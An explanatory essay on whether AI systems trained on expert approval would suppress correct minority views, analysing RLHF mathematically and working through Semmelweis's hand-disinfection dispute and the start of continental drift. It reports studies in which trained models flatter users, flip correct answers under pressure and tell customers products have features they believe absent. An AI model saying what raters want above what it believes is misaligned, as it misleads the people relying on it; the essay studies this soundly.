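# Overturned expert consensus as a test for AI trained on expert approval

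## What the test asks and how an answer is scored

Scientific consensus is the view that most qualified people in a field share at a given time. It is usually an outsider's best guide, but it is occasionally wrong. Most of the relevant experts rejected hand disinfection in obstetrics, continental drift, the bacterial cause of peptic ulcers and the airborne spread of COVID-19 before later evidence established them.

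These episodes bear on artificial intelligence because companies train many AI systems on human approval. The system produces answers, people rate them, and training shifts the system towards the kind of answers the raters liked. An approval-trained agent is an AI system whose training reward is how highly human raters, or a model of them, judge its outputs. This works well when the raters are experts and the experts are right. The historical test covers cases where the experts were wrong. The test is to treat the experts of 1847 or 1920 as the raters, and work out what an agent trained on their approval would have said about the disputed claim and what it would have told people to do. Nobody trained an agent on the approval of Viennese obstetricians, so any verdict about such an agent is an inference from what those obstetricians praised and condemned.

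### From ratings to a reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

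The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. Each answer y gets a score r(y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to a rival y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If nine raters in ten prefer y, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Training then maximises the average score minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model.

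Truth enters this process only through what the raters believe. For much of what assistants do, that doesn't matter. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where "better" can only mean "preferred", and contrasts them with a question about who the president is, which has a right answer. A disputed scientific claim also has a right answer, but nobody can look it up at the time, so the raters' preferences are used instead. Developers also use rewards that come from checking answers automatically, which Lambert counts among the main parts of current training, but these work only in domains where answers can be checked. Developers can also give raters a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Experts often write these rubrics, as physicians do for medical AI, and expert opinion then enters through the criteria.

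*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that such an agent would voice a minority view less often than experts hold it. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the best policy under RLHF produces y rather than y′ at the starting model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent runs from 10 to 100. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that favours neither answer, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% in the output. Under the same conditions, a claim favoured by one rater in ten appears about once in 3.5 billion answers, and a claim favoured by four in ten appears less than 2% of the time.

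Slocum and colleagues note that when raters differ through random error, this sharpening is useful because it works like a majority vote and filters out the noise. Raters disagree with one another on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they trained on, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to chance. But the formula treats a dissenting tenth of a profession the same way whether its dissent is noise or it consists of the only people who have read the data.

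The starting model has its own bias. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a model trained on published literature takes the field's consensus as its prior, which biases it against ideas that differ too much from that consensus. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, under the RLHF formula, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters like it. An agent trained in 1920 would have learned from geologists' textbooks before any geologist rated its answers.

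### An overseer who takes his time

An agent could pursue the approval an overseer would give after long thought, rather than quick ratings. *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not actually rate anything, so the hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that took Arthur a fraction of a second, and can have powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight to help him. A later version of the proposal, *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, has the agent maximise how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection".

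Working practice is very different from this. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions. The reward model then learns to predict those assessments. Nobody spends a long afternoon thinking about the answer, as Hugh would, or estimates what he would have concluded.

Christiano also saw a limit that more time would not obviously remove. Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. In chess, an approval-directed agent plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, rather than the moves that are good, as an ideal agent would. A true claim that the experts reject is like a good move that Hugh mistakes for a blunder. He may recognise it after reflection, but Christiano favoured periods of only a few hours, because short reflection is easier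 to predict and gives Hugh's values and beliefs less chance to change in strange ways. Some professions took decades to change their minds. A few hours with the dissenter's full data might have been enough for some of them and far too little for others, so each case has to be judged separately.

### Two kinds of dissent, four kinds of rating

Correct dissent is a claim that most relevant experts rejected when someone made it and that later evidence established. Mistaken dissent is a claim that most relevant experts rejected and that later evidence also counted against. How an agent fares with either depends on what its raters know and on what exactly they judge:

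- Immediate rating: raters judge the agent's claim on what they already believe.
- Considered rating: raters judge the claim after studying the dissenter's full evidence and the replies to it.
- Next-step rating: raters judge a recommended trial or measurement, not the claim itself.
- Rating after results: raters judge the agent's advice once they know its outcome.

Which of two models scores higher can depend solely on when people rate them. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. The 200 people who tried the two models rated them almost equally right after the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the rating of the model trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65,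 while the other model's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first model and 23% with the second.

A shopper soon finds out whether advice was good, but a profession finds out whether a claim is true only when someone runs the trial. Experts who think the claim absurd have little reason to run it, so a rating that waits for results may never arrive. Liang and colleagues avoided the delay by simulating the outcome, but this would not help much in a scientific dispute, because a simulator trained on the medical textbooks of the day would presumably return the result those textbooks predicted. The next-step rating is attractive because an expert who is sure that a claim is wrong can still approve of a cheap way to check it.

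The considered rating, though it looks like the fair one, can still favour the consensus if experts check some answers more closely than others. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model of a user who does not know how reliable an AI system is on her topic and a company that wants the system to look as reliable as advertised. The company earns nothing for agreement with the user. Yet if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal reporting policy pulls some answers towards what she already believed, because a check tends to expose a system that is less reliable than advertised. If she checks all answers at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate away from her prior belief. By analogy, experts who examine unorthodox answers closely and accept orthodox ones with little checking would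 push an agent towards orthodoxy, even if each separate review was scrupulous. Experts giving a considered rating therefore have to scrutinise the consensus answer just as closely.

### One procedure for every case

For each historical case, the analyst first chooses a date, because a claim can be a weak guess in one year and a well-supported finding ten years later, and an agent that rejected it in the earlier year made no mistake. The analyst then names the raters, who are the professors, referees or committee members a developer of the time would plausibly have hired. The next step is to list the evidence available on that date, including evidence against the claim but excluding anything that came later, especially any mechanism that later made the claim respectable. Finally, the analyst applies the four ratings to determine what each would have rewarded.

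The next-step rating takes the stakes into account, and an example from Christiano shows why. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is most likely to be the best action. Christiano suggests that Hugh instead penalise a fatal crossing very heavily and needless caution only slightly. Similarly, raters who reward only the advice most likely to be right would reject a trial of any claim they thought less likely than not, even if the trial took only a few weeks and the claim, if true, would save thousands of lives.

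### Working out when the agent speaks up

Let q be the agent's probability that a claim is true, and let a be the share of raters who approve of asserting it. Suppose the agent must either assert or deny the claim, and raters who disapprove of the assertion approve of the denial.

An approval reward then pays a for asserting and 1 − a for denying, so the agent does better to assert whenever a exceeds 1/2. The probability q does not come into it. The agent could be certain and still deny. A reward for truth pays q on average for asserting and 1 − q for denying, so assertion wins when q exceeds 1/2. Now blend them, with weight w on truth and 1 − w on approval. Assertion wins when

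wq + (1 − w)a > 1/2.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a claim that 90% of its raters reject, so q = 0.9 and a = 0.1. The left side becomes 0.1 + 0.8w, which exceeds 1/2 only if w is greater than 0.5. The agent therefore asserts the claim only if truth counts for more than half of the reward. For any claim with q above 1/2 and a below 1/2, w must exceed (1/2 − a)/(q − a).

| Agent's probability q | Share of raters approving a | Weight on truth w must exceed |
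|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

New dissent usually belongs near the bottom of the table, since early evidence seldom justifies 90% confidence. The weight w also has to be backed by actual rewards for truth. Developers can't reward truth on the disputed question during the dispute, so they can only reward it on questions that already have answers and hope the habit carries over.

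An agent can propose a trial as well as assert or deny the claim. It can tell the experts that the claim is probably false and that a six-week trial would settle the question, and win approval for both statements. The relevant number is then the share of raters who would approve of the trial, which can be high even when a is low.

### What the agent believes and what it says

Keeping q and a apart assumes that an agent can believe one thing and say another, and measurements show that language models do this. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated a model's belief from the probability it gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and compared that with what it told a customer. Before training for user satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8%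 of cases where it had information that the feature was missing. After training, those figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers' index of indifference to truth, which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. The models were small and are now old, and the ratings came from simulated shoppers, so the direction of the change is more likely to hold for expert raters than its size.

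Work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, finds the same split. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only the questions that a model still answers correctly after the answer options are swapped, then counts how many of those answers flip when a user states a wrong opinion. More answers flip over several rounds of conversation than in one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simply asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites another group's work tracing such behaviour to late layers of the network overriding an internal representation that was already correct.

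In the historical cases, the difference affects whether the knowledge can be recovered. Suppose an agent had worked out from mortality tables that hand disinfection saved lives, but told its raters the opposite. It would still have the knowledge, and a different question might draw it out. An agent whose training never led it to that conclusion would have no such knowledge to recover. Old journals and minutes give us a fair idea of a, but a much weaker idea of q, which depends on how well the agent reasons. We can therefore judge what an agent would have said more confidently than what it would have believed.

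### A telephone to Archimedes

In March 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Archimedes's Chronophone*, an earlier thought experiment about thinking beyond the beliefs of one's own era. It imagines a device that lets a person today talk to Archimedes of Syracuse but transmits cognitive strategies instead of words. If the speaker says that women should have the vote, Archimedes hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant such as Hiero II, because the speaker's strategy was to repeat what their own culture considers wise. "The Earth circles the Sun" arrives as "The Sun circles the Earth". A careful philosophical argument does no better if the speaker knew its conclusion before building it. Archimedes hears something nonobvious only if the speaker puts in something nonobvious, such as a doubt they really hold about the accepted methods of the present day. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Chronophone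 Motivations*, gives the purpose as finding ways of thinking that work when nobody knows the destination in advance.

If your strategy is to say what the qualified people of your time would rate highly, Archimedes hears whatever the qualified people of Syracuse rated highly. Even "run a trial" does not reach him, because respect for experiments is itself a commonplace of modern culture. Yudkowsky has the scientific method come out as Plato's disdain for staring at things. This limits the next-step rating, which can only help where raters already think that trials settle questions.

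A commenter under the original post objected that the device could not work even in fiction, because no unique translation exists between present and past ideas. The historical test needs no translation, because it uses the raters and evidence of the time. A vintage language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, comes even closer to having a real person from the past on the other end of the device.

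### Why mistaken dissent has to count

An agent that endorsed every claim the experts rejected would be right about hand disinfection, continental drift, the cause of ulcers and the airborne spread of COVID-19, but it would also endorse every quack cure of the past two centuries. In *The Galileo Gambit*, the medical blogger Orac (2017) complains about quacks who cite Galileo and Semmelweis as though rejection by the establishment counted in their favour, and borrows Michael Shermer's reply that "heresy does not equal correctness".

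Suppose, for illustration, that experts reject 100 claims, 5 of which are correct. A conformist agent endorses none of them, so it makes no false claims but misses the 5 correct ones. A contrarian endorses all 100 and is wrong about 95. A fairly good judge might recognise 80% of the correct claims and fall for only 10% of the mistaken ones. It would then endorse 4 correct claims and 9 or 10 mistaken ones, so about 70% of its dissents would be wrong. The true proportion of rejected claims that turn out to be correct is hard to establish, but the lower it is, the larger the share of the judge's dissents that will be wrong.

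A fair score therefore needs to include both the share of correct dissents each agent endorses at the chosen date and the share of mistaken ones. Putting more weight on truth in the reward does not guarantee an improvement in both. With w = 1 the agent says whatever it thinks is more likely than not, so if its probabilities are bad, it will endorse mistaken dissents. The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Washing hands for no reason takes some time and makes skin sore, whereas giving up a treatment that works for one that does not can kill. An agent that recommended a trial of all 100 claims would find the 5 correct ones and waste 95 trials, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a trial costs.

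## Hand disinfection in Vienna's maternity wards, 1847 to the 1880s

Childbed fever is an infection that follows childbirth. In the nineteenth century it killed many mothers who gave birth in hospitals, and nobody yet knew that bacteria caused it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian assistant physician at the Vienna General Hospital, concluded that doctors were carrying the disease on their hands from the autopsy room to the delivery room. He made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply. But most obstetricians rejected his explanation, and he died in an asylum in 1865, about fifteen years before germ theory confirmed the core of it.

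The hospital's figures suggest that Semmelweis's successor kept the hand wash while bitterly opposing the theory behind it, contrary to the popular story that doctors refused to wash and mothers went on dying. For an agent trained on the approval of Viennese obstetricians, whether doctors should wash would therefore have been a separate question from why the women were dying.

### Two clinics in one hospital

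In October 1840 an imperial decree assigned all the male students at Vienna's maternity hospital, who were training as obstetricians, to its first clinic, and all the female students, who were training as midwives, to its second. The clinics alternated admissions every 24 hours, except that the first clinic admitted patients for 48 hours each weekend, so a woman's clinic depended mostly on the day she went into labour. According to Semmelweis's *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861), 9.9% of mothers died in the first clinic and 3.9% in the second from 1841 to 1846. The real gap was wider, because in bad periods the first clinic transferred sick patients to the general hospital, which counted their deaths as its own. In 1839, before the decree, the two rates had been 5.4% and 4.5%.

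Semmelweis also looked at mortality going back to the hospital's opening in 1784. For almost forty years it was usually around 1%. In 1823 a new professor, Johann Klein, introduced teaching on corpses, and mortality jumped to 7.5%. After that it was high but erratic, falling from 8.1% in 1826 to 2.2% in 1827 for no known reason.

Many physicians blamed "atmospheric influences", vaguely defined conditions of air and weather that could spread over a whole region. The hospital's two clinics shared the same weather, but this did not rule out the explanation, because textbooks of the time allowed that the atmosphere might do harm only in combination with something local, as Scholl (2012) points out in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*. Semmelweis therefore compared the same month across different years. January mortality in the first clinic was 20.8% in 1842 and 3.2% in 1847,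 and every other month also had good and bad years, so the disease followed no season.

Semmelweis devoted ten tables to overcrowding as a possible cause of the deaths. The busiest month was January 1846, with 336 births and a death rate of 13.4%, yet 24 of the 76 months he examined had fewer births and a higher death rate. Scholl notes that this doesn't refute the overcrowding explanation, since crowding might do all its harm once it passes some threshold.

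Other explanations were easier to test. The first clinic delivered women on their backs and the second on their sides, so Semmelweis switched the first clinic to side delivery. He also asked the priest who brought the last rites to stop ringing his bell there, in case the sound was frightening patients to death. Neither change stopped the deaths. The authorities then had the two clinics exchange wards, but the cause of the deaths moved with the staff. An eyewitness quoted by Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, reported that "deaths followed the first clinic into the ward of the second".

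In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. His body showed the same inflammations as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis reasoned that the knife had carried "cadaverous particles" into Kolletschka's blood and that doctors' hands were carrying them into the women. Midwives did no autopsies, so they would not have carried the particles. Soap evidently did not remove all of them, because doctors' hands still smelled of the morgue after washing.

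### The wash and its results

Semmelweis introduced the chlorine wash in mid-May 1847. The table below uses his counts of deaths and births, with the rates recalculated because some of the printed rates contain errors.

| Period | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846, no wash | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| January–March 1847, no wash | 27 of 928 (2.9%) | 1.0% over all of 1847 |
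| April–May 1847, wash from mid-May | 93 of 606 (15.3%) | 1.0% over all of 1847 |
| June–December 1847, wash | 56 of 1,841 (3.0%) | 1.0% over all of 1847 |
| 1848, wash | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

Mortality in the first seven months with the hand wash was no lower than in the first three months of 1847, without it. Semmelweis attributed the low mortality in those three months to the previous assistant, who had seldom visited the morgue that winter. He also wrote that mortality in late 1847 was below the rate in the midwives' ward, which his own figures contradict.

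The first version of the rule was too narrow. Examiners washed in chlorine when they entered the labour room but used only soap between patients. In October 1847 a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where rounds began, and eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. Semmelweis concluded that matter from living bodies could also cause the disease, and required chlorine after any examination that might soil the hands. In November nearly every patient in a room died after a woman with a festering knee was admitted to it. He decided that air could sometimes carry the matter too, and began to isolate such patients. Under the wider rules, there were no deaths in March or August 1848.

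### Supporters and critics

Semmelweis left the early announcements to others. Ferdinand von Hebra wrote editorials about the discovery in the journal of Vienna's medical society in December 1847 and April 1848, and in the second he compared it to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Josef Skoda, a leading clinician, proposed a commission of inquiry and lectured on the discovery to the Academy of Sciences in October 1849. Carl Haller published the clinics' figures for 1839 and 1840 in a report on the hospital. The Classics of Medicine Library's *Notes from the Editors*, which tell the traditional heroic story, also list the pathologist Karl Rokitansky, Gustav Michaelis of Kiel and Friedrich Wieger of Strasbourg as supporters.

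Some of this help did harm. Hebra's first editorial claimed a fall from 18% to 2.45%, but his "before" figure covered only April and May 1847, the two worst months of the year. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, note that after Semmelweis left the city, neither Skoda nor Rokitansky ever mentioned him in lectures or in print. They suspect that the younger professors had used his results against Klein, Semmelweis's chief and one of the faculty's old guard.

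Klein put the fall in deaths down to natural variation, as did Carl Levy, professor of obstetrics in Copenhagen, and an 1850 editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris*. The editorial was responding to annual figures published by Wieger, including the 1.27% for 1848. Kadar and Croft, who translated both pieces, think the main objection in Europe was that the fall in deaths after washing began did not prove that washing was the cause. The editorial cited the "capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics", and the example of 1827 made that objection plausible. But an epidemic that ebbs by itself should ebb in both clinics, and from 1847 to 1848 mortality rose slightly in the midwives' clinic while it fell from 5.0% to 1.3% in the doctors' clinic.

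Levy also thought that the trace of matter under a fingernail was far too small to kill anyone. This was a sensible objection, because Semmelweis's theory included no living agent that could multiply in the body. Semmelweis believed that decaying matter made the blood disintegrate. In 1849 he tried to demonstrate this in nine rabbits, and seven developed changes like those in the dead mothers. But further experiments the next year gave ambiguous results.

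Semmelweis's critics found his claim of a single cause hardest to accept. He came to define childbed fever as a fever caused by absorbing decaying animal matter, so by definition it had no other cause. Physicians of the time defined diseases by their symptoms or by the damage they did to the body, and most diseases defined that way do have many causes. One critic called his solution a verbal trick. Jadraque and Carter find that up to 1860 everyone who responded to Semmelweis either rejected his central claim or misunderstood it.

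Semmelweis published late, which made his discovery easy to misunderstand. He first lectured on it publicly in May 1850, left Vienna abruptly that October, and published his full account only a decade later. A journal notice from 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, credits him with proving that the disease passes "from patient to patient through the medium of the physician". Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had suspected as much in 1795, and Oliver Wendell Holmes of Boston in 1843. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, describes English practitioners who already disinfected their hands with chlorine and changed their clothes after seeing an infected patient. Semmelweis thought changing clothes was unnecessary, and he held that a corpse or a festering wound could start the disease without any earlier case. British doctors could mistake his discovery for something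 they already knew. Most continental physicians rejected contagion and could dismiss his discovery as the same theory.

Accepting Semmelweis's explanation also meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of their own patients. He included himself, writing that only God knew how many women had gone to their graves early because of him.

### The wash without the theory

Carl Braun took over as assistant in March 1849 and opposed Semmelweis's theory for the rest of his career. His 1855 textbook lists infection from corpses 28th among thirty possible causes of childbed fever, but nearly a third of its discussion of causes is about that one. Braun accepted that chlorine helped against such infection, but warned that the washings "could not be trusted blindly" and barred students from examining women on any day they had touched a corpse.

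Jadraque and Carter calculated how many women this saved. Mortality during Semmelweis's 22 months of washing was about 2.2%. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, Braun's clinic had 66 more deaths than expected at that rate, whereas a return to the mortality of 1846 would have meant about 2,208 more. About 97% of the benefit therefore continued under Braun, a chief assistant who rejected the theory. The calculation uses a higher mortality figure for 1846 than Semmelweis's annual table gives, but with his figure the share is still about 96%.

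These mortality figures and Braun's own statements suggest that he kept up the washing, but Semmelweis accused him of neglecting it. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, side with Semmelweis and point to 1854, when mortality in the first clinic reached 9.1%. The figures Jadraque and Carter used end in 1853. But mortality in the midwives' clinic was also very high in 1854, at 6.2%, so careless medical students are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

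Many other hospitals adopted the wash without the theory, according to Lynøe and colleagues. Opinion on the theory began to shift in the 1860s. Joseph Späth, a Viennese obstetrician whom Semmelweis had counted as an opponent, had accepted it by 1864 and remarked that nearly all his colleagues were convinced, though few admitted it. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* notes that Joseph Lister then introduced antiseptic surgery, and that Louis Pasteur grew *Streptococcus* from the blood of a woman with childbed fever about thirty years after Semmelweis's studies. With germ theory, doctors had an agent that could multiply and was small enough to hide under a fingernail. Semmelweis himself was slower to receive credit. Sinclair says that at a London debate in 1875, very few English teachers of midwifery seemed to know of his discovery. By 1899, the Glasgow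 physician Robert Jardine was crediting Semmelweis, in *An Address on Aseptic Midwifery*, as the first to practise aseptic midwifery.

### Whether the rejection was reasonable

Lynøe and colleagues argue that the resistance to Semmelweis was mainly "eminence-based", resting on the authority of senior men rather than on evidence. They compare him with Lister, whose results won quick acceptance even though they covered only 75 surgical patients and used earlier patients as the comparison. Lister aimed his antiseptic spray at the air above the wound, which fit the prevailing belief in bad air and did not imply that surgeons' hands carried infection. His work also came after Pasteur's research on germs.

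Klingvall's summary of the article for Uppsala University, *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?*, says doctors rejected the findings because they did not fit accepted thinking, not because the evidence was weak. The article itself also blames Hebra for publishing too early, when the data were poor and the theory still covered only corpses as a source of infection. A misprint of 912 births instead of 312 for February 1847 also lowered the apparent mortality before the wash was introduced from 7.8% to 5.6%. Lynøe and colleagues think the 1848 results would have been much more persuasive, and say they stayed unpublished until 1861. But Wieger published the 1848 figure in April 1849, and the Paris editorial still rejected it as proof, so better numbers alone would probably not have been enough to persuade doctors.

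They also suggest that Semmelweis should have presented the chlorine wash as a "black box", reporting that it reduced deaths without saying how it worked. Scholl's analysis gives this some support. The fall in deaths was good evidence that washing worked but weaker evidence that cadaverous matter was the cause, since in principle the chlorine could have been curing patients directly. However, the October outbreak shows the drawback of a black box. The rule being tested, to wash on entering the room, failed to prevent eleven deaths. Semmelweis knew how to change it because he had a theory about what was on the hands.

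The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013) that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers had taken him for, and that this makes the long rejection of his views much less surprising. Kadar and Croft dispute part of her case. They say she describes Semmelweis as twice announcing the only cause of the disease before he reached his final theory, and they reply that he never published any such earlier version. Their reply is persuasive, but it doesn't justify everything Semmelweis concluded from his tables.

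Other historians have blamed his personality. Sherwin Nuland held that Semmelweis's arrogance offended nearly everyone. Jadraque and Carter find this unlikely for the Vienna years, when a friend described him as "a jolly companion", and Kadar's *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis* (2019) calls the character-flaw story a myth. Politics is a more plausible explanation, since Semmelweis identified as a Hungarian while Hungary was in revolt against Vienna, and his chief was close to the ruling Habsburgs.

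The phrase "Semmelweis reflex" poorly describes what happened to Semmelweis. It now means the automatic rejection of new evidence that contradicts established beliefs, and dissenters of all kinds invoke it. Braun, however, studied the evidence at length and adopted the part that saved lives. Levy and the Paris editorial gave reasons, at least one of which was hard to answer before germ theory. The theory they rejected was also partly wrong, because living bacteria cause the infection and people with no contact with decaying matter can carry them. The phrase fits Klein best, but even he had seen mortality fall sharply once before without chlorine.

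### Applying the four ratings

The natural raters are the professors of obstetrics and their assistants, such as Klein, Braun and Levy. Skoda, Hebra and Rokitansky, Semmelweis's best-known supporters in Vienna, were not obstetricians, so a developer hiring specialists in childbed fever would probably have left them out. The test is worth running for January 1848, after seven months of washing, and for January 1849, after a full year of the wider rules. The verdicts are inferences from what the obstetricians wrote and did.

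**Immediate rating.** At either date, an agent rewarded for pleasing these raters would almost certainly have denied that decaying matter was the only cause of childbed fever and offered a long list of causes, much like Braun's. Its answer on the wash alone is less certain. Braun later called it "the height of irresponsibility" to examine a woman with hands that smelled of corpses, so advice to clean them might have scored well as one precaution among many. English raters who believed in contagion would have approved of the wash, so the agent's advice would have depended on the city where its developer recruited raters.

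**Considered rating.** In January 1848 careful raters had good grounds to withhold judgement. Mortality with the wash was no lower than in the previous winter, and the doctors' clinic was still losing about three times as many mothers as the midwives' clinic, much as it had for years. An agent that called the theory unproven would have been right. A year later the gap between the clinics had closed, and the full tables supported a narrower claim, that contaminated hands had caused most of the excess deaths in the doctors' clinic. Braun's textbook is the nearest thing to a considered rating by a hostile expert. In it he accepted hands as one cause but played down their importance. A fair number of raters might therefore have accepted the narrow claim, but hardly any would have accepted the universal one. Judged by later knowledge, that is not a bad result. The serious mistake would have been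 to reject both claims, as the Paris editorial came close to doing.

Under next-step rating, raters who rejected Semmelweis's theory could still have approved the hand wash as a trial, and several people at the time did something like it. Semmelweis got permission to start washing in 1847, before he had convinced the profession. Hebra used his editorials to ask the heads of other maternity hospitals to report results for or against. In 1850 Ernst Brücke, the professor who ran the second round of rabbit experiments, advised that only a continued clinical trial could settle the matter. By then Klein had declined to extend Semmelweis's post.

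Approval would have depended on the kind of test, however. The commission Skoda proposed was to compare monthly deaths with a list of the assistants and students on duty and their work in the autopsy room. This would have been an excellent test of the theory and might have explained the months of low mortality in early 1847. The faculty adopted the proposal but left Klein off the commission. He protested, and the ministry stopped the inquiry before it began. Semmelweis says that officials treated such information as grounds for personal denunciation. An agent seeking Klein's approval would have recommended more washing long before it recommended an audit of who had infected whom. Even if it had persuaded a majority of the faculty to support the audit, the audit might not have happened, since one offended professor with friends in the ministry could stop it.

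**Rating after results.** Death rates would have shown whether the wash worked, but only after a year or more. Monthly mortality in the first clinic stayed below 5% for 22 months, from June 1847 to March 1849. Its longest previous run below 5% since 1841 had been four months. The new run passed that in October 1847, but during an outbreak that made the wash look like a failure. The comparison with the midwives' clinic became convincing only during 1848.

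A deliberate trial could have been faster, but nobody in Vienna was running them. Suppose half the women in the first clinic had seen only examiners who washed before every examination, and the true death rates were 10% without washing and 3% with it. Over two months, with about 600 women giving birth, around 30 would have died in one half and 9 in the other, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. This calculation assumes the deaths were independent, but the October outbreak shows that they came in clusters, so a reliable answer would have taken longer.

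Even a perfect count of deaths would not have shown which theory of the disease was correct. Semmelweis lost 1.3% of his patients in his best full year, and Braun lost 1.2% in his best twelve months. An agent trained to reduce deaths would have earned nearly the same reward whether it attributed the disease to one cause or to thirty, provided that it told doctors to wash their hands.

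## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Viennese obstetricians could adopt hand washing while rejecting the theory behind it. Geologists had no similar compromise, because continental drift was a claim about the distant past and involved no practice they could adopt.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, and opposition was especially fierce in the United States. Between 1963 and 1968, evidence from the sea floor made drift part of plate tectonics, the modern theory that rigid plates carry the continents. According to the historian Naomi Oreskes in *Continental Drift*, the plates are 80 to 100 kilometres thick and move 3 to 10 centimetres a year.

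### Wegener's case

Wegener noticed in a colleague's new atlas that the east coast of South America fits the west coast of Africa, and that the edges of the continental slopes fit better than the shorelines. Mapmakers had remarked on the resemblance centuries earlier. Wegener took the fit seriously only in the autumn of 1911, when he came across a survey of the fossils and rock layers that distant continents share. In January 1912, after about four months of reading geology, he presented his theory to geologists in Frankfurt.

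O'Hara (2018) recounts in *Continental Drift* that geologists working in Africa and India had already concluded by the 1870s that those lands were once connected, because they contain similar fossil plants and reptiles. The usual explanation was that the land in between had sunk. Wegener objected that a continent cannot sink to the bottom of an ocean, because gravity surveys had shown that continents float on denser material, a principle called isostasy. "Thus we are forced to consider the alternative interpretation", he wrote in a letter that Scientific American quotes, meaning that the continents had separated.

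Wegener's best evidence came from ancient climates. Rocks roughly 300 million years old in South America, South Africa, India and Australia contain glacial debris, and some lie on bedrock scratched by moving ice. If the continents had never moved, ice must have covered most of the southern hemisphere, yet the north had no confirmed glacial deposits of that age. When Wegener put the southern continents back together, the ice fitted into one cap around the South Pole, no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages.

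Geologists took a deposit near Boston for glacial debris of the same period, but Wegener's map placed Boston close to the equator. In 1924 Wegener and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, suggested that geologists were wrong about the deposit's age or its glacial origin. A critic in 1926 could fairly have called that suggestion special pleading, although geologists did eventually assign the deposit to a much earlier period.

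Other parts of the theory were wrong. Wegener at first believed that continental rock melts at a higher temperature than the rock beneath it, so that solid continents could move through a fluid. In fact, continental rock generally melts at a lower temperature. The table of contents of Wegener (1922) lists a westward drift of the continents and a "flight from the poles". He explained these motions by tidal forces and an effect of the Earth's rotation, both far too weak to move a continent. Krause (2007), in *Die Polfluchtkraft*, finds that the rotational force played an essential part in Wegener's writings.

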